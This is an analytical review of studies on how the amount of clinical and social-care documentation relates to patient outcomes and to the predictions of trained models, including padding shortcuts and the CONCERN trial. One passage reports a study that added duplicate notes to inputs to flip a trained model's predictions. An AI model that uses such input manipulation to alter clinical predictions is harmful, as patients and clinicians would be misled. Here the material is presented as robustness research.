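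The association is less consistent than the averages suggest. On general wards, patients with three or more comments were 1.27 times as likely to die before discharge, but having at least one comment was not associated with survival. In intensive care, comments were not associated with survival. Because every patient in the study had an arrest, the results cannot show whether comments predict arrest.

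In intensive care, more frequent measurement was even associated with better survival. Patients were 1.96 times as likely to survive cardiac arrest if nurses recorded their oxygen saturation more than once an hour, and 1.97 times as likely if nurses recorded their blood pressure at least 1.5 times an hour. Closer monitoring might have helped staff respond faster, but there were only 42 intensive care patients. Collins and Vawdrey made 28 comparisons, testing seven measurements against two kinds of survival in two groups of patients. Two comparisons were statistically significant, and one or two would be expected by chance at the usual threshold.

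The relationship may also change direction within one hospital population. *Improving Hospital Process Management through Process Mining* (2026) found that COVID-19 patients with four or five vital-sign checks a day had lower mortality and shorter stays, but that mortality rose again above six checks. The researchers attribute the rise to case mix, since unstable patients need more checks. They suggest that the lower mortality at four or five checks reflects timely observation, but case mix could explain that just as well. A model with a single weight for the number of checks would average over the fall and the rise in mortality.

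*Contribution of Free-Text Comments to the Burden of Documentation* raises the same objection to studies that link comments to death, because severe illness may have led staff to write more of them. It also reports that about 210,000 comments contained 700,000 words, or just over three words each, so a count of comments is a poor guide to the amount of text. Most of the hospital evidence likewise concerns tests, charges, days with data or entries rather than the amount of text, so it makes an effect of note length plausible but does not measure one.

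The 2026 heart attack study by Ma and colleagues adjusted for more clinical detail than the study of laboratory tests did. Patients with an adverse outcome averaged 5.59 nursing entries a day, compared with 4.02 for the others. Adjusting for heart function, kidney function, the extent of coronary disease and other factors lowered the odds ratio per additional daily entry from 1.58 to 1.29. Among patients who never needed intensive or coronary care, the adjusted odds ratio was 1.22, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was 1.01.

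Adding two variables to the clinical model, the number of entries per day and whether nurses had documented heart rhythm monitoring, raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.76. Volume alone may therefore account for only part of the gain. A check for overfitting on resampled data gave slightly lower figures, 0.70 and 0.75.

Ending the count at the first adverse event excludes the extra charting that follows it, but it can also raise the average daily count for patients who have early events. If staff make eight entries about every patient on the first day, when they admit and treat them, and two on the second, a patient who has no event in those two days averages five entries a day. A patient who has an event after 24 hours averages eight, even though staff charted both identically. This could have inflated the association, because a quarter of first events happened within 28 hours. Ma and colleagues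 also tried other windows, including the first 24 hours after admission, and describe their sensitivity analyses as generally consistent.

A more basic problem is that the published numbers are inconsistent. Patients averaged 9.36 vital-sign records a day but only 4.62 nursing entries, even though nursing entries are defined to include vital signs. The paper also reports that 168 patients had at least one of five adverse events, but the counts for those events add up to only 149. The abstract includes prolonged hospital stay in the outcome, but the methods section does not. Adding the 129 long stays would make the total large enough to account for the 168 patients, but a long stay is a much weaker sign of harm than a death or a major bleed. With 438 patients, 18 deaths and these discrepancies, the study provides little evidence that entry counts improve prediction.

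### A recorded score as a warning sign

Whether doctors wrote down one particular item can also predict outcomes. Performance status is a rating of how well a cancer patient manages everyday activities, and doctors use it to decide on treatment. Lamé, El Mejdani and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Cancer Patient Performance Status Documentation*, searched the reports of 68,479 patients with a new cancer diagnosis at 15 Paris hospitals and found a performance status score for 41% of them. Of the patients with a score, 25% died within a year, compared with 12% of those without.

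This comparison ignores the score itself, so a patient whom doctors rated fully active counts the same as one confined to bed. It also does not adjust for the type or stage of cancer, which both affect who gets a score. Doctors had recorded a score for 58% of patients with lung cancer but only 22% of those with skin cancer. Patients whose cancer had spread by diagnosis had 3.29 times the odds of having a score, after adjustment for age, sex, cancer type, hospital and number of reports. Much of the gap in survival may therefore reflect how advanced the cancer was.

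The search covered reports from 90 days before the first cancer code to 365 days after it, so it overlapped with the year in which the researchers counted deaths. If a doctor first recorded a score in month ten because the patient was declining, that patient joins the group with a score, but a model making a prediction at diagnosis would not have had that score. The overlap can also have the opposite effect, since a patient who dies in the second week has little time to receive a score. The 25% and 12% therefore describe an association over the whole year, not how well a score recorded at diagnosis would predict death.

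Lamé and colleagues also counted each patient's reports, a measure closer to the amount of written text in a record. Patients with more reports were more likely to have a score in at least one of them, as with any feature that records whether something is mentioned anywhere. The 3,221 patients with no relevant reports were less likely to die within the year (8% compared with 18%). More than a quarter of them had skin cancer, and the researchers caution that some of these patients' reports may not have reached the research database.

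Local practice also made a large difference. The share of patients with a recorded performance status score ranged from 19% at one hospital to 63% at another, and large differences remained after adjustment for patients' characteristics. Some hospitals had report templates with a field for the score, and some had a dedicated secretary for the meetings where specialists discussed treatment, while elsewhere doctors took the notes themselves. A missing score would therefore be more informative at the hospital with 63% than at the one with 19%, but a model trained on the pooled records without a variable for hospital would treat both the same way.

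## Social care and mental health records

Most of a social care record is prose, so researchers can measure the amount of text directly instead of counting tests or chart entries. In England, the writers are mainly social workers, occupational therapists and care managers who work for local authorities. An authority must assess everyone who asks for publicly funded care, and its staff then keep notes on what follows.

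*Understanding adult social care using Large Language Models with administrative records* (Rickman, 2024) gives several reasons why social care staff write notes. Notes describe a person's needs, track the care and its cost, and give the local authority a defence if someone complains or goes to court. Rickman, a former social worker, recalls writing down the reasons for every decision and for not taking other actions. The title of a paper by Lillis, Leedham and Twiner, *'If it's not written down it didn't happen'*, sums up the defensive motive. Staff who write partly to protect themselves will probably write most about cases where someone might later question their judgement, and these don't always involve the people with the greatest physical needs.

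The writing also comes in bursts. Lillis, Leedham and Twiner (2020), in *Time, the Written Record, and Professional Practice*, interviewed social workers and watched some of them at work. Of the 60 who estimated how much of their working day they spent writing, 57 said half or more. One worker wrote 18 case notes in a week about a man with dementia while trying to find him respite care, because he had become aggressive towards his wife and carers. Over the next six months she wrote 37 more notes about him and a request for a long-term placement. Another worker wrote three notes in a week about a homeless young man with mental health needs.

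In the dementia case, the same crisis produced both the notes and the request for a placement. Other text is added on a schedule. For example, one council requires social workers to see each child in need every six weeks and hold a review meeting every 12 weeks, so a child's file grows even if nothing changes.

The London dataset, which Rickman also used, has 1.14 million case notes on 3,046 people. The median person has 302 notes, and the range is 2 to 2,585. The 50 people with the most text average about 160,000 words each, compared with about 9,400 for the 850 with the least. Some of this gap exists because the notes span 2008 to 2020 and people used services for different lengths of time.

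Rickman found that the number of notes and the number of words were nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation between the number of notes and the cost of a person's care was only 0.29, so cost accounts for about 8% of the variation in note counts. An annual review that changes nothing, a family dispute or an investigation into possible abuse can all generate notes without adding to the cost. Rickman found the weak correlation reassuring, because a very high one would have meant that researchers could model services by counting notes, with little need for a language model to read them.

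### Checking a measure of loneliness

Social care forms often have no box for loneliness, so Rickman and colleagues trained a language model to decide whether a sentence indicated loneliness or social isolation. They tested it on 3,573 sentences about people whose notes were not used in training. The model found 87% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as indicating loneliness, and 95% of its flags were correct.

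They then ran it on text from within 90 days of the first care assessment for 1,331 people. It flagged at least one sentence in the assessment form for 43% of people, in the case notes for 44%, and in both for 26%. The first two shares are close to those in a national survey, where 38% to 45% of comparable people were lonely or isolated, depending on the measure.

That resemblance is weak evidence that the flags are correct. The accuracy figures imply about 25 false flags among the 3,026 test sentences that did not indicate loneliness, or 0.8%. The rate is probably much lower in ordinary text, because the researchers chose informative sentences for annotation. But most of these people were also in the later care home study, where the average was about 560 case note sentences per person. If one sentence in a thousand were falsely flagged, independently of the others, a person with 560 sentences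 would have a 43% chance of at least one false flag. Errors alone could therefore produce a share close to the model's 44%.

Day-centre attendance provides a stronger check. Day centres offer company to older people at risk of loneliness, so a valid measure should predict who goes to one. Rickman and colleagues modelled attendance within 90 days of the assessment, controlling for the amount of text, age, sex, ethnicity, living alone and several care needs.

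| Where the model flagged loneliness | Odds ratio for day-centre attendance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment form | 5.74 | 3.02 to 11.87 |
| Case notes | 8.11 | 3.80 to 20.11 |
| Either | 9.65 | 3.47 to 40.16 |
| Both | 8.35 | 4.57 to 16.09 |

The flag almost certainly reflects something in the content of the notes. If it were only a proxy for a long record, controlling for length should have removed most of the association, but even the lowest of the four odds ratios is above 5. The amount of text was statistically significant only in the model that used the case note flag.

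However, the notes may record the arranging of the service they are used to predict. Staff who write the notes also arrange day-centre places, and the 90 days of text overlap with the 90 days in which the researchers looked for attendance. The annotation rules also counted a referral to a befriending service as a sign of loneliness. A worker who decides that someone needs company might write up a befriending referral and book a day centre on the same afternoon, and the referral would then appear to predict the attendance. The assessment form is less prone to this problem because staff usually complete it before they arrange services. Its odds ratio is the lowest, which fits this explanation, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to draw a conclusion from the difference.

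### Text and care home entry

For the care home study, Rickman and colleagues narrowed this group to 1,101 people. They left out anyone who went into a care home immediately, since these moves tend to follow a sudden event such as a stroke. They also required the model to flag both the form and the case notes, which gives some protection against false flags in long notes.

| Group | People | Mean amount recorded | Standard deviation |
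|---|---|---|---|
| Entered a care home | 252 | 691.6 | 513.0 |
| Still in the community | 347 | 513.4 | 457.5 |
| Died without entering a care home | 502 | 522.9 | 412.1 |
| Recorded as lonely | 308 | 627.4 | 462.7 |
| Not recorded as lonely | 793 | 531.7 | 451.7 |

The paper's methods section describes these amounts as the number of case note sentences, but a note under the table calls them the number of case notes. They must be sentences, because the 1,101 people had 62,603 case notes in the period, or about 57 each, which is far too few to give averages above 500.

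People who entered a care home had 35% more text in their records than those still in the community, and lonely people had 18% more than the rest. The amount of text was therefore a possible confounder. The large standard deviations mean the groups overlap heavily, so text volume alone would be a poor predictor of who enters a care home.

The people who died had barely more text than those who remained in the community. If the amount of text were a general sign of frailty, they should have had more. Longer text was instead associated with a move that usually takes staff a lot of work, such as visits, calls to relatives and negotiations over a placement. Some of the extra text may come from planning the move, if the move took place within or soon after the 90 days.

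Before any adjustment, 32.5% of lonely people and 19.2% of the others entered a care home, an odds ratio of 2.03. Adjusting for the amount of text, care needs, services and demographic factors lowered the odds ratio to 1.45, which removes nearly half of the association on the log-odds scale. The paper does not show how much of the reduction came from text volume. Cognitive impairment probably explains much of it, because it was the strongest predictor of care home entry and half of the lonely people had moderate or high cognitive needs, compared with about a third of the others.

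The survival models handled the amount of text differently because it did not fit their assumption that each variable multiplies the rate of care home entry by the same factor throughout the follow-up. Rickman and colleagues therefore divided people into three bands, with fewer than 440 sentences, 440 to 999, and 1,000 or more. Each band had its own underlying rate of entry over time, so the models compared lonely people with others in the same band. The main model gave the hazard ratio of 1.32 for loneliness, and a second method, which keeps people who have died in the comparison, gave 1.39. Under the second method, lonely people entered a care home an estimated 85 days earlier, on average, than people whose other characteristics were the same.

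Bands control for length only roughly. At the same false-flag rate as before, the chance of at least one false flag in the case notes is 36% with 450 sentences and 63% with 990, yet both lengths are in the middle band. The logistic regression used the exact count and also found an association with loneliness, so the banding is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Rickman and colleagues see the amount of text as useful in its own right. They suggest that it captures how complex a case is, beyond the person's care needs, and that councils could include it in an automatic risk estimate 90 days after the first assessment. The low correlation between the amount of text and care costs fits this interpretation, but it would also fit differences between workers, some of whom write twice as much as others about similar people. The models have no variable for the worker or team.

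Councils have also changed how they produce notes since 2020, when the London records end. In *AI-based gender bias could thwart care delivery, research finds*, Lepone (2025) reports that more than half of English local authorities use AI tools such as large language models in social work. Where these tools draft the notes, a sentence count may no longer reflect how much a worker chose to write.

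### Why an odds ratio of 1.00 does not mean no effect

In the care home paper's logistic regression, the amount of text has an odds ratio of 1.00 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.00, p < 0.001). This statistically significant result looks like no effect because the odds ratio is for one extra sentence, which changes the odds too little to show at two decimal places.

Suppose the true figure is 1.0008. This value is illustrative, but it is about what the group averages and standard deviations imply before adjustment. It rounds to 1.00, yet over 500 extra sentences the effect multiplies up:

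1.0008^500 ≈ 1.49

Someone with 1,000 sentences in their record would then have 1.49 times the odds of entering a care home compared with an otherwise similar person with 500, slightly more than the odds ratio of 1.45 for loneliness. If the paper had reported the effect per 100 sentences, the odds ratio would have been 1.08.

The printed 1.00 could also be rounded from 1.004 per sentence, which would multiply the odds by more than seven over 500 extra sentences, or from 0.9992, which would cut them by a third. Readers therefore cannot tell the direction of the effect from the printed figure, although the higher average among people who entered a care home suggests that it is upward.

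The illustrative value also gives a rough estimate of how much text volume could have distorted the result for loneliness. Lonely people had about 96 more sentences on average, and 1.0008^96 is about 1.08. The adjustments reduced the odds ratio from 2.03 to 1.45, a factor of 1.40. On these assumptions, the difference in average text volume explains only a small part of the reduction.

### Loneliness in mental health records

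The gap in record volume was much larger in a study of mental health care. *Associations between recorded loneliness and adverse mental health outcomes* (Parmar, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 26,737 patients under the care of a large South London provider on 30 June 2012. A text-search algorithm searched the previous two years of records for statements that the patient was lonely, and found them for 4,483 people. These patients had a mean of 279.6 documents on file, compared with 85.1 for the others.

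This was an any-mention feature, so patients with more documents were more likely to qualify. These patients also had more past contact with services, which could itself predict more contact later. The researchers therefore adjusted for the number of documents as a proxy for contact.

Every model in the paper includes that adjustment, even the first, which the discussion section calls unadjusted. Readers therefore cannot see directly how much it changed. The raw outcomes allow a rough reconstruction:

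| Outcome | Raw ratio, lonely to others | Adjusted for documents only | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face contacts per year | 1.95 | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| Days under the service's care per year | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| First crisis episode | about 2.2 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| First emergency presentation | about 1.7 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| Death | about 1.2 | 1.14 | 0.93 |

The raw ratios for contacts and days are one group's average divided by the other's. The other three are approximate hazard ratios, calculated from the share of each group that had the event. For example, 37.7% of lonely patients and 19.2% of the others had a crisis episode (an admission or a period of intensive home treatment). If the ratio between the two groups' rates stayed constant and follow-up was equally long in both, the hazard ratio is ln(1 − 0.377) / ln(1 − 0.192), or about 2.2.

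On this reconstruction, adjusting for documents removed more than half of the association with crisis episodes on the log scale, and about a quarter of that with face-to-face contacts. It barely changed the associations with emergency presentations or death. Adjusting further for demographic factors, diagnoses and medication weakened most of the associations again and eliminated the one with death.

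An earlier study of almost the same patients, *Associations between loneliness and acute hospitalisation outcomes among patients receiving mental healthcare* (Parmar, Ma and colleagues, 2021), used a cruder measure of contact. It recorded whether each patient had a completed Health of the Nation Outcome Scales form, a routine rating of symptoms and social functioning. Patients with a form had 4.19 times the odds of being recorded as lonely, regardless of the ratings on it. This is another example of informative presence, because the existence of one document predicts the content of others. But a yes-or-no variable is a weak control for record volume, because it treats a patient with a form and ten documents the same as one with a form and a thousand.

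### When the writer also arranges the service

Adjusting for the amount of text cannot remove every effect of how staff write. Two equally lonely people might each have 600 sentences on file. One has a worker who is concerned about isolation, writes about it and books a day-centre place. The other has a worker who focuses on meals and medication. Recorded loneliness would then predict day-centre attendance, even though the two people are equally lonely and have equally long records.

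Workers' priorities appear to affect what they record. In the care home study, 17.5% of people with high personal care needs were recorded as lonely, compared with 32.2% of those with low or no needs. Rickman and colleagues suggest that staff may focus on immediate dangers such as falls and pressure ulcers when someone has high physical needs, but also that these people may actually be less lonely.

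It therefore matters who decides the outcome. The staff who write the notes also decide who gets a day-centre place, an outcome that was very strongly associated with recorded loneliness. Other people mostly decide general hospital admissions, which are recorded separately in national hospital data. For emergency admissions, the 2021 study by Parmar and colleagues found a fully adjusted hazard ratio of 1.15 (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.22). Neither mental health study found an association with death after full adjustment.

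These studies differ too much in their patients and methods for the figures to be directly comparable, but the pattern is what one would expect if part of the association came from staff acting on concerns they had recorded. Loneliness itself may also affect how much people use services. Parmar and colleagues suggest that lonely people with few other contacts turn to health professionals for company, which would increase face-to-face contacts without necessarily affecting survival.

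## What trained models do with note length

Even if sicker patients have longer records, a model may not use record length in its predictions. To find out, researchers have to trace a trained model's predictions back to its inputs, or change the amount of text and see whether the predictions change. In 2020, Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez traced the predictions of ISeeU2, their network for predicting death in intensive care.

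The network was trained on nursing notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care for 16,970 patients, of whom 1,659 died. The notes came from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston hospital database. The network's AUROC was 0.863. A version limited to the first 24 hours reached 0.816, compared with 0.745 for SAPS-II, a standard severity score. Notes averaged 1,431 words for patients who died and 1,233 for survivors. Longer stays cannot explain the difference, because every patient stayed more than 48 hours.

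### Padding as a sign of survival

The researchers first removed stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of"). To fit ISeeU2's 500-word input, they then cut words from the start of longer texts and added zeros to the start of shorter ones, so a patient's text with 420 remaining words began with 80 zeros. The network converts each word into ten numbers, detects patterns in stretches of five words and combines the results into a probability of death. It processes a zero like any other word, so training can link zeros to an outcome.

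The researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to measure what each word contributed to the prediction. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a network has only two inputs, the word "intubated" and one zero. It predicts a 10% risk of death with neither, 30% with the word alone, 6% with the zero alone and 20% with both. Adding the zero first lowers the predicted risk by 4 percentage points, and adding it after the word lowers it by 10, so its Shapley value is −7. The word's value is +17, and the two values add up to the 10-point rise from 10% to 20%.

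With 500 inputs there are far too many combinations to try, so the researchers used a faster approximation called DeepLIFT. It compares the network's output for a patient with its output for a reference input, here the average of the numbers that represent the words. It then works backwards through the network's layers to divide the difference between the two outputs among the inputs.

Most of the zeros had values that pointed towards survival, which suggests that the network had learned to associate short notes with survival. But the values are relative to an average input, so a zero may point towards survival partly because it is not a word that points towards death. Changing the number of zeros while keeping the words the same would test the association more directly.

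### How well length alone would predict death

Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez do not report an AUROC for length alone, but their medians and quartiles allow an estimate. The median was 1,135 words for patients who died and 934 for survivors. The middle half of each group ran from 890 to 1,492 words and from 711 to 1,286. If the logarithm of length follows a normal distribution in each group, then

AUROC = Φ( ln(1,135/934) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

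where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of log length among those who died and those who survived. The middle half of a normal curve spans 1.349 standard deviations, so σ₁ = ln(1,492/890)/1.349 = 0.38 and σ₀ = ln(1,286/711)/1.349 = 0.44. The result is Φ(0.33), or about 0.63. (The same calculation with the raw means and standard deviations gives only 0.55, because a few enormous records, including one of 33,771 words, inflate the standard deviations.)

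The network's input did not reflect most of this difference, because every record with at least 500 words left after stopword removal had the same input length. If stopwords made up 30% of the text, only records below about 714 words would have any padding. Under the same normal assumption, that is about 27% of survivors and 11% of those who died, and the presence of padding alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.58. If the published word counts already exclude stopwords, the shares drop to about 8% and 2%, and the AUROC to 0.53. The network must therefore have got most of its accuracy from the words.

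Truncating notes to the last 500 words does not remove every effect of length. If a nurse writes 1,500 words at a steady pace over 48 hours, the network receives only the notes from the final 16 hours. If a patient's notes total 500 words, it receives the notes from all 48 hours.

### A strength or a shortcut

Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez regard the use of note length as a strength. They compare it to how earlier networks improved their predictions by using patterns of missing measurements. They say the statistical methods behind traditional risk scores lack this flexibility.

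The same paper also warns that deep networks easily fit spurious correlations, and it offers coloured displays of the notes so that clinicians can check whether the reasons for a prediction make medical sense. Clinicians can check a phrase such as "large clots" as a reason to predict death, but not a row of zeros, which gives them no medical reason to assess. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider problem as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on features, such as templates, that may not work at another hospital or in another year.

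Suppose a new template adds 100 words, none of them stopwords, to the notes of the patient with 420 words. The padding disappears, and if padding does lower the network's predicted risk, the prediction rises although the patient is no sicker. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez tested ISeeU2 only within one hospital, so their results support using length there while charting habits stay the same, but provide no evidence about other hospitals.

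### Removing and adding duplicated text

Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022), in *"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, used two methods to remove duplicated text from hospital notes and compared how models performed on four prediction tasks. Removing the text usually did little harm to performance and in some cases improved it significantly. The researchers then added duplicate notes to the inputs of trained models and were able to turn correct predictions into wrong ones.

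These two results are compatible. Models could do without the duplicates because they added little information. But a duplicate changes the input's length and word proportions, and it can push other text past the input limit. A trained model's weights may not suit the altered text. The second experiment was a deliberate attack, so it shows that repetition can change a prediction but not how often ordinary copying does so. Some repetition is informative, such as when a problem persists. *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks* (2023) therefore describes a classifier, developed with help from two physicians, that identifies duplicated sentences with no clinical relevance.

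Cahoon and colleagues repeated the removal experiment with newer models. Their software, TRACE, deletes template text and keeps only the first copy of repeated passages. They used a language model to convert up to 32,000 tokens of each patient's most recent notes into numbers and trained separate classifiers on the original and shortened versions.

| Outcome | Text removed | AUROC, original notes | AUROC, shortened notes |
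|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bleeding after childbirth | 31% | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Readmission within 30 days, Stanford | 30% | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| Readmission within 30 days, MIMIC-III | 12% | 0.712 | 0.708 |

The text that TRACE removed evidently contributed almost nothing to the ranking of patients. But the classifiers could have used note length, because patients whose staff had typed more would generally still have longer notes after the clean-up.

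The types of error did change. For readmission at Stanford, the odds of correctly identifying a readmitted patient were 1.25 times as high with the shortened notes, and the odds of correctly clearing a patient who was not readmitted were 0.77 times as high. If the original classifier had identified 60% of readmitted patients and cleared 80% of the others, the new figures would be about 65% and 75%, so staff would see more false alarms. For bleeding after childbirth, the shift was in the opposite direction. Cahoon and colleagues chose a new decision threshold for each classifier, which may explain some of these shifts.

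### When accuracy depends on length

Record length can also affect a model's accuracy without predicting the outcome. A model might do better on long records because they contain more facts, even if people with and without the outcome have equally long records.

*Bespoke Large Language Models for Digital Triage Assistance in Mental Health Care* (Taylor, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2024) used records from an NHS provider in Oxford to recommend one of five specialist teams for each referred patient. Accepted and rejected referrals had similar amounts of text. The two medians were 1,367 and 1,463 tokens, a gap of 7%. The main text gives the lower figure for accepted referrals, while an appendix gives it for rejected ones. The paper also reports an overall median of 1,323, which cannot describe the same set of referrals because it is below both medians.

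However, the model picks the team for a referral rather than predicting acceptance, and the researchers trained it only on accepted referrals. The similar medians therefore do not rule out length as a predictor, because patients of one team might have much longer records than patients of another.

The model's F1 score rose with record length, from records under 128 tokens to those over 4,096. F1 combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The extra text in longer records cannot be the only explanation, because F1 also rose for a version that read at most the 512 most recent tokens. That version gets the same amount of text from a record of 600 tokens as from one of 5,000.

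Patients with long records may simply be easier to place with a team. The researchers' definition of a record could also contribute, because each record runs from referral to discharge and may include notes the accepting team wrote after taking the patient on. If so, a longer stay with an eating disorders team would produce more notes about eating disorders, and the model would have an easier task than a clinician who has only the referral and earlier history.

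Another drawback of F1 for these comparisons is that it depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose a model finds 90% of the patients who will die and wrongly flags 20% of those who will survive, whatever the length of their notes. If 30% of patients with short notes die and 70% of those with long notes do, its F1 is 0.76 for short notes and 0.91 for long ones. The model distinguishes the two outcomes equally well in both groups, and F1 differs only because length predicts death.

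In *Large Language Model Capabilities in Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prognostication*, Chung, Fong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo, which newer language models have since overtaken, up to ten notes written before each patient's operation. They then divided the patients into thirds by the total length of their notes. With longer notes, the model was better at predicting death in hospital and ASA class, the anaesthetists' rating of general health, but worse at predicting admission to intensive care and the length of stay in the recovery room and in hospital. Differences in how common deaths and intensive care admissions were in each third could explain part of the pattern for those two outcomes. They cannot explain the results for length of stay, which the researchers measured by the average error in minutes or days. Patients with longer notes may have had longer and less predictable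 stays, or the model may have handled long inputs badly.

Tests on reading tasks can separate these explanations more easily, because the answer is already in the notes. *MedicalBench* (2026) found almost no correlation between note length and GPT-5's accuracy in extracting medical concepts (r = 0.02, 90% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.07). In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), several models answered questions almost as well from the longest quarter of records as from the shortest. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, dropped from 96.4% on the shortest to 93.8% on the longest. One model whose input limit was too short for the longest records fell from 92.6% to 6.2%. Long notes therefore no longer make facts much harder to find, provided they fit within the limit. But a model that extracts facts accurately from a long record may still give too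 much weight to the record's length when it estimates risk.

### Language models that estimate risk

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test how a language model's risk estimates change with the amount of text. Cahoon and colleagues come close with an experiment on 279 liver transplant recipients. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can read a million tokens at once, to predict five-year survival from the original notes and from the TRACE versions, which were 24% shorter. They did not train the model on either version, so any change in its predictions had to come from the text. F1 was 0.36 with the original notes and 0.35 with the shortened ones (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.032 to 0.007). However, individual predictions can change even when F1 scores are similar, and the study did not test whether patients with longer notes received higher risk estimates.

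In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) invented 50 psychiatric patients with 15 relevant features each, then added up to 50 irrelevant details, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate, five at a time. Four language models scored each patient's risk of hospitalisation, five times for every combination of model, prompt and profile. The scores generally moved further from their starting point as details were added, and the first five details caused the largest shift. GPT-4o mini showed the effect with all four prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with only one.

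Part of the first shift comes from how it was measured. The researchers took the absolute difference between two averages of five scores, and random variation alone makes that difference greater than zero, even if the models ignore the first batch of details. If the scores are normally distributed around an unchanged mean, the expected difference is about half the standard deviation of a single score.

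The added details also changed the record's content, not only its length. One model treated a driving licence as a reason for higher risk, and being bilingual appeared as a reason for lower risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence that irrelevant facts can affect a score than that record length can. It also used lists of features, and models may behave differently with real notes.

### Models trained on coded records

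Foundation models for health records learn from long sequences of coded events and are then adapted to many prediction tasks. *Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the sequence such models need. The sickest patients typically have the longest sequences, so a short input limit removes the most history from the people hospitals most want to identify. Across 14 prediction tasks, AUROC tended to rise with longer limits, up to 16,000 tokens, although one type of model became much worse. Predictions were less accurate for patients with repetitive records or irregular gaps between events. The study did not test whether the number of events itself raised the predicted risk.

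In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on MIMIC-IV and used a separate algorithm to find hospital stays that the model represented in unusual ways. In the training data, these stays averaged 465 tokens in the first 24 hours, compared with 63 for the rest, and 10.5% of them ended in death, compared with 1.6% of the rest. Most of the difference in length is probably due to intensive care, the only setting that MIMIC-IV's bedside charting tables cover. In the first 24 hours, 87% of the unusual stays involved intensive care, compared with 8% of the others.

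The researchers also tracked how far the model's internal representation of a patient moved as it processed each event. A longer total path predicted death, even after they adjusted for the largest single jump and for how unusual the stay was. Each extra event adds a step to the path, and the analysis did not adjust for the number of events, so path length may partly reflect how much was recorded.

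Burkhart and colleagues then applied the Boston model, with simple classifiers trained on its representations, to patients in Chicago.

| | Boston | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens in the first 24 hours | 97 | 405 |
| In intensive care within 24 hours | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Died in hospital | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| AUROC for death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 |
| AUROC for a stay of a week or more | 0.783 | 0.651 |
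| AUROC for later intensive care admission | 0.795 | 0.529 |
| AUROC for later mechanical ventilation | 0.853 | 0.610 |

The Chicago records had about four times as many tokens, although the share of patients in intensive care was almost the same and mortality was only slightly higher. If the classifiers had learned to associate many events with intensive care, that association would have helped little in Chicago, where ordinary stays also had hundreds of events. This could help explain why predictions of later intensive care admission fell almost to chance.

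Other causes are possible. The Chicago data came from the COVID-19 pandemic, and Burkhart and colleagues point to differences in patients, triage policies and documentation, but they did not measure how much each contributed. Training the whole model further on Boston outcomes, then training on a small set of Chicago patients, raised the AUROC for later intensive care admission to 0.766.

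## A randomised trial of a warning system built on nurses' charting

The developers of CONCERN, the warning system introduced earlier, deliberately based it on the extra checks and entries that worried nurses make, then tested it in a randomised trial.

Rossetti (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives the example of a nurse who takes vital signs every two hours on a ward that requires them every six, so the patient has 12 sets of readings a day instead of four. In a second example, a nurse withholds a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate, usually around 90 beats per minute, is around 60. That is within the normal range, so a score based on vital signs would not rise.

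### From charting to a coloured score

Rossetti and colleagues (2021) set out a general three-step framework. Researchers look for patterns in how clinicians use the record system, interpret them as signs of clinicians' decisions and knowledge, and then use them to predict outcomes. The second step requires people who know clinical work. For example, respiratory rate is the only vital sign that hospital staff still measure by hand in patients who are not on a ventilator, so frequent entries mean someone keeps going to the bedside to count breaths.

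That paper's version of the model had 55 main inputs. Fifteen charting actions each supplied two inputs, one for common hours and one for uncommon ones. Another 21 inputs covered topics in nursing notes, and four covered the date, the time and how long the patient had been in hospital.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues developed the model tested in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024) on 217,166 hospital stays from 2015 to 2019. It uses the previous 24 hours of a patient's records to predict deterioration in the next 24. Deterioration meant a cardiac arrest, a rapid-response call, sepsis, a transfer to intensive care or death. The model consists of many decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the trees before it. The researchers trained it at one of the two health systems, where its average AUROC was 0.95, and validated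 it at the other.

The two systems used different record software. In the data for the 2021 paper, one had about 5,600 data points per patient and the other about 1,000. A model that relied on the total number of entries would probably have transferred badly between them. CONCERN instead counts specific actions, such as temperature readings, that mean the same thing in both systems.

The software recalculates the score every hour and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses, doctors and other prescribers see when they log in. It does not interrupt them with an alert. They can click the icon to see which factors produced the score and how it has changed, going back up to 72 hours.

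Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) published the plan for the trial in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. They set the colours so that about 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow, although later in the paper they give 10% as the limit for yellow. A colour therefore shows roughly how a patient ranks against others, not a particular probability of deterioration. The researchers expected yellow to be the most useful colour because staff usually already know that a red patient is in trouble.

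### The trial and its results

The trial took place in four hospitals across two health systems in the northeastern United States. The researchers randomly assigned 37 wards and intensive care units to show the score and 37 to continue with usual care. One health system ran the trial from October 2020 to October 2021, and the other ran it the following year. Hospital rules on when to call for help were the same in both groups.

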